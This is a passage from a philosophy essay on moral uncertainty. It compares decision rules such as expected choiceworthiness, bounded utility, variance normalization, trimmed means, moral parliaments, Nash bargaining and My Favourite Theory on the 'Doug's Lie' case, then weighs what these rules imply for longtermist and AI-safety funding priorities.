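Suppose someone is 99% confident in the bounded rule, gives MEC the other 1%, and averages the two rules' scores. They should choose the first act, which averages about 10 to the second act's 5. But if the million were a billion, MEC would score the second act at about 10,000, while the bounded rule would still score it at 5. The second act's average would rise to about 105, and they should choose it instead. In Doug's case, MEC gives lying a score of −∞, so any credence in MEC would make lying's average −∞ and rule it out.

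Baker doesn't conclude that people must reason this way, because there is no accepted method for choosing between rules, and comparing their scores may make no sense. But anyone who adopts the bounded rule has to explain why they may disregard MEC when so much more seems to be at stake if MEC is right.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) goes further in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, arguing that people who are unsure about fanaticism should act as fanatics. Suppose someone is 50% confident that value is bounded and has three offers. The first gives 50,000 units of value if value is bounded. The second gives 10 billion units if it is unbounded. The third gives a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of infinite value, again only if value is unbounded. The second offer seems better than the first. The third is better than the second for anyone who maximizes expected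 value on the unbounded view, so by transitivity it is also better than the first. The essay extends this argument to people who give fanaticism only a one in ten billion chance of being true.

The step from the first offer to the second assumes that a unit of value means the same on both views. Michael O'Connor rejects that assumption in a comment on the essay. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only some judgements that an outcome on one view is better than an outcome on another. Those judgements are still intertheoretic comparisons, and a defender of the bounded rule could refuse to make them. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that the argument would let deontology dominate consequentialism, because the two value fundamentally different things. If so, the argument gives Doug no reason to obey the absolutist theory. MacAskill and colleagues cannot easily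 avoid the problem this way, since they hold that moral theories share a common scale.

A different answer is that no higher-order rule exists. On this view, which Baker calls hard externalism about decision theory, people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which one it is. Doug could then use the bounded rule, if it is correct, and give MEC no weight. But some philosophers say the same about morality, that people should do what the true moral theory requires. If they were right, Doug would need neither MEC nor the bounded rule. Anyone who gives this answer therefore has to explain why uncertainty about morality should affect what people ought to do while uncertainty about decision theory should not, a question Baker leaves open.

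### Equal influence for every theory

Other rules prevent swamping by changing how much influence a theory can have. MacAskill and colleagues use variance normalization to combine theories whose units cannot be compared. They rescale each theory's scores so that their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, and then apply MEC. If Doug did this for all theories, higher stakes would not give any theory more influence.

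A score of −∞ leaves the variance undefined, so Doug would first have to give the lie a finite score of −W. When there are only two options, a variance of 1 always puts their scores two points apart, so lying gets +1 on utilitarianism and −1 on absolutism whether W is 200 or 200 million. After weighting by credence, lying wins by 0.98 to −0.98, as it did under the Borda rule. With two options, the method therefore amounts to a vote weighted by credence.

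With more options, the method takes account of how strongly each theory favours one over another. MacAskill's doctor should still split the drug between the human and the chimpanzees, because that option scores about 2.1 after normalization and the others about 1.1 each. But the method removes any difference in stakes between theories. Baker illustrates this with someone evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of famine relief and Dudeism, a mock religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should devote far more to helping others than to relaxing, but normalization gives both outlooks equal weight.

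One response is to normalize each theory's variance over every possible option instead of those available now, so that a theory can have high stakes in some decisions and low stakes in others. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this variance is undefined for theories with no upper or lower limit on choiceworthiness, such as total utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues can avoid this by weighting the possible options by a prior probability, but Gustafsson considers the weighting ad hoc.

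*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo et al., 2023) keeps the original scores but uses a trimmed mean to limit the effect of extreme ones. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of credence from the top and bottom of each option's scores before averaging the rest. In the paper's example, a robot has two options with expected choiceworthiness of −100.99 and −11.98, so under MEC it should choose the second. These totals would result if the options scored −1 and −2 on theories with 99% of the credence, and −10,000 and −1,000 on a theory with the remaining 1%. With those scores, the trimmed means are −1 and −2, so the robot should choose the first option.

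Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism mathematically and prove that two rules avoid it: choosing the option with the highest trimmed mean, and choosing the one with the highest median. In Doug's case, trimming 5% from each end removes his entire 1% credence in absolutism, which scores lying at −∞, so he should lie. But if his credence in absolutism were 6%, one percentage point would remain after trimming, and lying would again score −∞. A rise in credence from 4% to 6% would therefore take absolutism from having no influence to deciding the choice.

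The median has no such threshold at low credences, but it gives minority theories even less influence. If a person has more than half their credence in one theory, that theory's score is the median for every option, so the other theories have no effect. Hedden's objection to My Favourite Theory then applies to the median too, because it ignores how much is at stake on the other theories. The median also requires more comparison between theories than MEC does. Adding 100 to all of one theory's scores never changes which option MEC selects, because every option gains equally, but it can change which theory's score is the median.

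### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord develop an idea of Nick Bostrom's. A person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will give each option a chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with small parties. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the person never has to act on an unpopular option that was drawn by chance.

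In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory she should have the pie, which she would enjoy most. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it. The absolutist delegates would then get the outcome they want on pork by allying with other delegates.

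Doug's parliament has 99 utilitarians and one absolutist, and there is no compromise to offer them, so it votes for the lie. The absolutist gains no votes by insisting that lying is infinitely wrong. If the parliament settled many decisions at once, the absolutist could offer to support the utilitarians on other matters in exchange for a ban on lying, but they would be unlikely to give up ten lives for a single vote.

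The main drawback is intransitivity. If three equally credible theories rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each with the support of two thirds of the delegates. Someone who makes such decisions one at a time may end up with a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Newberry and Ord think it is almost impossible to avoid fanaticism without accepting intransitivity. Considering a whole lifetime's choices together would remove the problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

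Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model the negotiation using the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. Each theory has a disagreement point d, which is its score if the talks fail. With two theories, the person picks the option, or the lottery over options, that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is its score on each theory and p is the credence in that theory. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a thousand multiplies every product by the same factor, so it changes nothing. The scores must be finite, so Doug would again have to score the lie at −W.

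His answer then depends on the disagreement point. If it is the worst available score on each theory, the solution is a lottery that gives him a 99% chance of lying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also suggest that it could represent doing nothing, which for Doug means refraining. Any chance of lying would then be worse than the disagreement point according to absolutism, and their model excludes agreements that are worse than that point according to any of the theories. Doug would therefore have to refrain, however low his credence in absolutism. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, no fact about what would happen without an agreement can settle which disagreement point is correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find their approach somewhat less prone to fanaticism than MEC, but tentatively judge MEC to be better overall.

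### My Favourite Theory and sequences of choices

My Favourite Theory avoids these complications. Doug follows the theory he thinks most probable, which is utilitarianism, so he lies. But utilitarianism has many versions, and what the rule recommends depends on how he counts them. If Doug divided his 99% equally among a hundred versions, each would have 0.99%, and absolutism, with 1%, would become his favourite theory. He would then have to let ten people die, even though the other hundred theories all favour lying.

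Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, thinks a good principle for counting theories can answer that objection. He now rejects the rule because of the choices it leads to over time. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60%. Whichever theory gains, they will then choose between a risky act, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a safe act, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, they should choose the risky act either way.

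If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument will support it. On that theory, the policy of choosing the risky act is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe act is worth 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. So the person knows in advance, without comparing the theories' units, that their policy is worse on both theories than always choosing the safe act.

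The same problem arises under the Borda rule and variance normalization, because each choice has only two options, and under the highest median, because one theory always has more than half the credence. A person could avoid it by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but Gustafsson replies that they would then have to ignore the new argument when it came. He concludes that rules without intertheoretic comparisons must either allow such sequences or let options that are no longer available affect what one should do. MEC avoids the problem if the theories share a scale, since the risky act then has an expected value of 3.4 and the safe act 4. This depends on the same kind of comparisons that let absolutism swamp Doug's decision.

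The table applies each rule to Doug's Lie, with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in absolutism.

| Rule | Verdict on Doug's Lie | Sensitivity to stakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC with −∞ | Refrain | Unlimited | Tiny credences decide, and opposing infinities leave no verdict |
| Bounded utility | Lie with a limit of 100, refrain with 1,000 | Fades near the limit | The choice of limit is arbitrary |
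| Ignoring small credences | Lie if the cutoff is above 1% | Unlimited above the cutoff | Small risks of disaster count for nothing |
| Risk-weighting | Refrain | Unlimited | Still fanatical unless it ignores small probabilities |
| Variance normalization | Lie | Only within each theory | Trivial and demanding outlooks get an equal say |
| Highest trimmed mean | Lie if trimming at least 1% from each end | Only for scores that survive trimming | A small change in credence can reverse the verdict |
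| Highest median | Lie | None across theories once one has over half the credence | Ignores large minorities |
| Moral parliament | Lie | Partial, through negotiation | Intransitive choices |
| Nash bargaining | Lie with 99% probability, or refrain | Only within each theory | Depends on an arbitrary disagreement point |
| My Favourite Theory | Lie | None across theories | Depends on how one counts theories |

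## What follows for longtermist and AI-risk priorities

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in our decisions now. Many longtermists give priority to preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by advanced AI. Whether an absolute prohibition interferes with that work depends on the means used. Most of the work, such as donating money or doing technical research on AI safety, uses means that few absolutists forbid. More absolutists would forbid deceiving the public or torturing someone to avert extinction. Some religious theories may not forbid any of this work but offer a rival aim with infinite stakes.

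### Donations, research and the risk of causing harm

Suppose Doug has $1,000 to give and is choosing between bed nets and AI safety research. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that bans lying. Neither donation involves a lie, so both get finite scores on that theory. Doug can therefore use MEC to compare them in the usual way, without the absolutist theory overriding the others.

The exception is a prohibition that covers any risk of causing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that nearly everything we do carries such a risk. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. That child and its descendants will affect other people's lives, so over the centuries the drive will probably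 cause a great many fatal accidents and prevent about as many.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare acting with unknown long-run effects to rolling enchanted dice. The roll earns you a dollar and will either save a life or kill someone, and you have no idea which is likelier. Most non-consequentialists, who deny that only results matter, would refuse to roll, because they think reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to help. Suppose that a death you cause counts twice as much as a life you save, and that a donation saves one child now but eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents another 1,000. The donation scores 1 + 1,000 − 2,000, or −999. Staying at home scores about 0, because you merely allow whatever happens next. It seems to follow that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and use it as an argument against the usual non-consequentialist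 position.

The philosopher James Lenman replies that effects nobody could foresee are morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this requires a probability threshold below which effects don't count. They argue that no single threshold works, because a risk small enough to ignore when it threatens one person may be far too large to ignore when it threatens a million.

Another reply is that a harm isn't your doing if it results from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen counter with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader acts wrongly even though the dictator does the killing and a competitor would have made the sale anyway. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that we may blame the trader but wouldn't blame every supply chain that made some murder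 possible. That seems right, because the trader knows what the weapons are for, while a shopper has no idea who will die or how.

A driver could also point out that the drive leaves nobody worse off in expectation, since it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of a community considering whether to buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save a greater number of patients on board. Buying it might improve everyone's chances of survival, yet it seems wrong. But communities already run ordinary ambulances, which occasionally kill pedestrians, and hardly anyone objects. The programmed ambulance seems wrong because it kills as a matter of policy, unlike a drive to the supermarket.

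Even keeping still may count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have done more than allow them to die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly what separates this case from ordinary inaction, but they think it is up to non-consequentialists to show that the difference matters.

Their preferred way out is to act for the sake of the long-run future, because the expected benefits are as enormous as the unforeseen harms and can outweigh them. A non-consequentialist could then work on preventing pandemics or AI catastrophes, but would be allowed to do little else. An absolutist who scores any risk of causing a death at −∞ cannot use this response, because no benefit can make up for that score. If staying at home also carries some risk, every option scores −∞ and MEC cannot rank them. Either way, a prohibition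 this broad applies to distributing bed nets and buying groceries as much as to AI safety research, so it gives no reason to prefer other priorities.

### Deceiving or torturing to prevent extinction

If deceiving the public would let Doug lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, any credence in an absolute ban on deception would rule it out, just as credence in a ban on lying did in the original case. The same would be true if he had to torture someone, even if the torture were certain to succeed.

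If Doug also gives some credence to an absolute duty to prevent extinction, both options come out at −∞ and the ban no longer vetoes deception. Lexical pairs can still rank the options. Suppose he has 1% credence in the ban and 1% in the duty, and a violation of either scores −1 in the first component. Deceiving people certainly violates the ban, so its expected score in that component is −0.01. Refraining makes a preventable extinction only one in a million more likely, so its expected score is −0.00000001. He should refrain unless he finds the duty a million times more plausible than the ban. If the deception were certain to prevent an otherwise certain extinction, he should deceive even if he found the duty only slightly more plausible.

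The best-known argument for longtermism avoids such cases. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021, now a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's 2025 *Essays on Longtermism*), Greaves and MacAskill first argue that the best options available today are best mainly because of their effects on the far future. That does not settle what anyone ought to do. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* asks whether longtermism might be true about what is best but false about what we ought to do, since many non-consequentialists think that constraints and personal interests can make doing what is best wrong or optional.

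Greaves and MacAskill argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the option violates no serious constraint, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think decisions about where to donate and which career to pursue meet these conditions, at least for most people in rich countries. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* calls this principle "extremely modest", because moderate deontologists already let high enough stakes override even the most serious constraints.

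Greaves and MacAskill consider whether the same argument could justify atrocities. They ask whether the French Revolution's long-term benefits, if it had any, would justify the guillotine. They say no, because something close to absolutism is much more plausible for wrongs that serious, and because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The second reason is empirical, so it would not help someone who really did face Doug's choice.

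Some non-consequentialists reject the argument even for donations, because they hold that tiny expected benefits to individuals cannot create an obligation, however many individuals there are. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people are sometimes required to vote or to fight in a war, although what each person does barely changes anyone else's prospects. They concede in a footnote that helping the far future instead of the present might mean passing up a chance to save many identified people, which voting and fighting in a war do not involve.

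### Religious theories with infinite stakes

A ban on lying affects longtermist work only when the work involves lying, but a religion that promises infinite rewards competes with all of it. If Baker is right that MEC makes the search for high-stakes theories a top priority, a foundation that followed MEC would fund comparative religion before AI safety.

Someone with a happy secular life might have a 0.01% credence in a religion that offers infinite reward to its followers and infinite punishment to everyone else. Whatever she does, she might end up saved or damned, so MEC can't rank her options. If she chooses whatever gives her the best chance of salvation, she must reorganize her life around a religion that she is 99.99% sure is false. This dilemma is clearest when the choice concerns her own good, but people who believe that other souls are at stake face a moral version of it too.

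A defender of MEC can reply that secular views can also involve infinite value. An infinite universe might contain infinitely many happy lives, and some secular theories rank higher pleasures infinitely above lower ones. Believers might object that salvation is by definition the best thing there is, but defenders of rival theories can deny that. It is therefore unclear which infinite aim should take priority, and preventing extinction might even come first, since it keeps alive the people who could find out. This reply makes MEC's verdicts less predictable without making them more sensible. AI safety would take priority only if some infinite theory happened to favour it.

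### Whether longtermism passes the same test

Longtermism, like absolutist theories, can determine what someone should do even if they consider it almost certainly false. Baker lists both among the high-stakes views that nobody knows to be false. If people should ignore absolutist theories because they find them so improbable, then those who find longtermism equally improbable should ignore it too.

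Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion would save 250,000 people. They also suggest, as a lower bound, that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe is extinction, the spending saves an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. On these figures, someone who cares only about present people should buy bed nets.

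Counting future people reverses the result. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that 10²⁴ people are still to come, which makes the same spending worth 10¹⁹ expected lives. Suppose a person splits their credence between a view that counts only present people and one that counts everybody, and a life is worth the same on both. Under MEC, they should fund AI safety if their credence in the second view is above about one in 60 trillion. For an absolutist theory with an infinite wrong, any credence above zero is enough, but this difference hardly matters in practice because few people could claim to be that certain of anything in ethics.

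Some critics of effective altruism call this "value dictatorship", because the size of the future eventually lets utilitarianism override every other value a person holds. The usual reply is that the charge applies only to MEC with intertheoretic comparisons, and that variance normalization, bargaining and My Favourite Theory don't let one theory take over. Critics answer that those rules avoid this only if they don't have to handle every possible set of options. Even if the reply is correct, it does little to help a longtermist who relies on the figure of 10²⁴, because these rules prevent absolutism by removing the advantage a theory gets from high stakes. Under My Favourite Theory, for example, a person who is 60% confident that only present people count should buy the bed nets.

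Longtermists can say instead that their view does not depend on a tiny credence. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, and if he accepts the version that adds up everyone's well-being, future people count in full on the theory he believes. Longtermism also would not have to override other theories if Greaves and MacAskill are right that plausible non-consequentialist theories require us to help the far future when the stakes are high enough. These are good answers for people who hold such views. Someone who is almost certain that we have no reason to create happy future lives cannot use the first answer, and would have to check whether the second still works without those lives.

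Doug still has to decide what to do about small chances of success, which are a problem even for someone certain of one moral theory. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. In their example, one can save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but almost certainly the thousand will die and no one will be saved. They suspect that any theory that avoids such gambles has worse problems. They also point out that society's chances of success are not so small. Cyclists sensibly wear helmets against the one in a million risk of dying on a 35-mile ride, and society's one in 100,000 chance is ten times that. They are less sure about individuals, since a $10,000 donor's chance of preventing extinction might be only one in ten billion.

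### AI risk without future people

People can also care about AI risk without counting future generations. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Saving that many people with bed nets would cost $32 million, so any project that achieves the cut for less does better than bed nets. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound on effectiveness, the same cut would cost $100 million. The case for AI safety over bed nets therefore depends on counting future people only if the work is less than about three times as effective as that bound, and nobody knows whether it is.

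The risk may not be small. Some AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, and Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of overall near-term extinction risk from about 1% to 50%. At 10%, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 800 million, and one can take that seriously without accepting longtermism or having an unusual attitude to small probabilities.

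But a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't give a particular person a 10% chance of preventing it. Governments that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million people in expectation. The donor who gives $10,000 for a one in ten billion chance of preventing the catastrophe would save 0.8 of a person in expectation, compared with 2.5 if the money went to bed nets, and would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The worry about fanaticism concerns the donor's chance of making a difference, so it remains however likely the catastrophe is.

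It is less clear that the donor should be assessed alone. A hundred thousand people each giving $10,000 would raise the $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, and together they would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. A rule that ignores chances below one in a million permits the group to fund the research but gives each member no reason to contribute. Anyone who adopts such a rule has to decide whether it applies to individual or collective actions.
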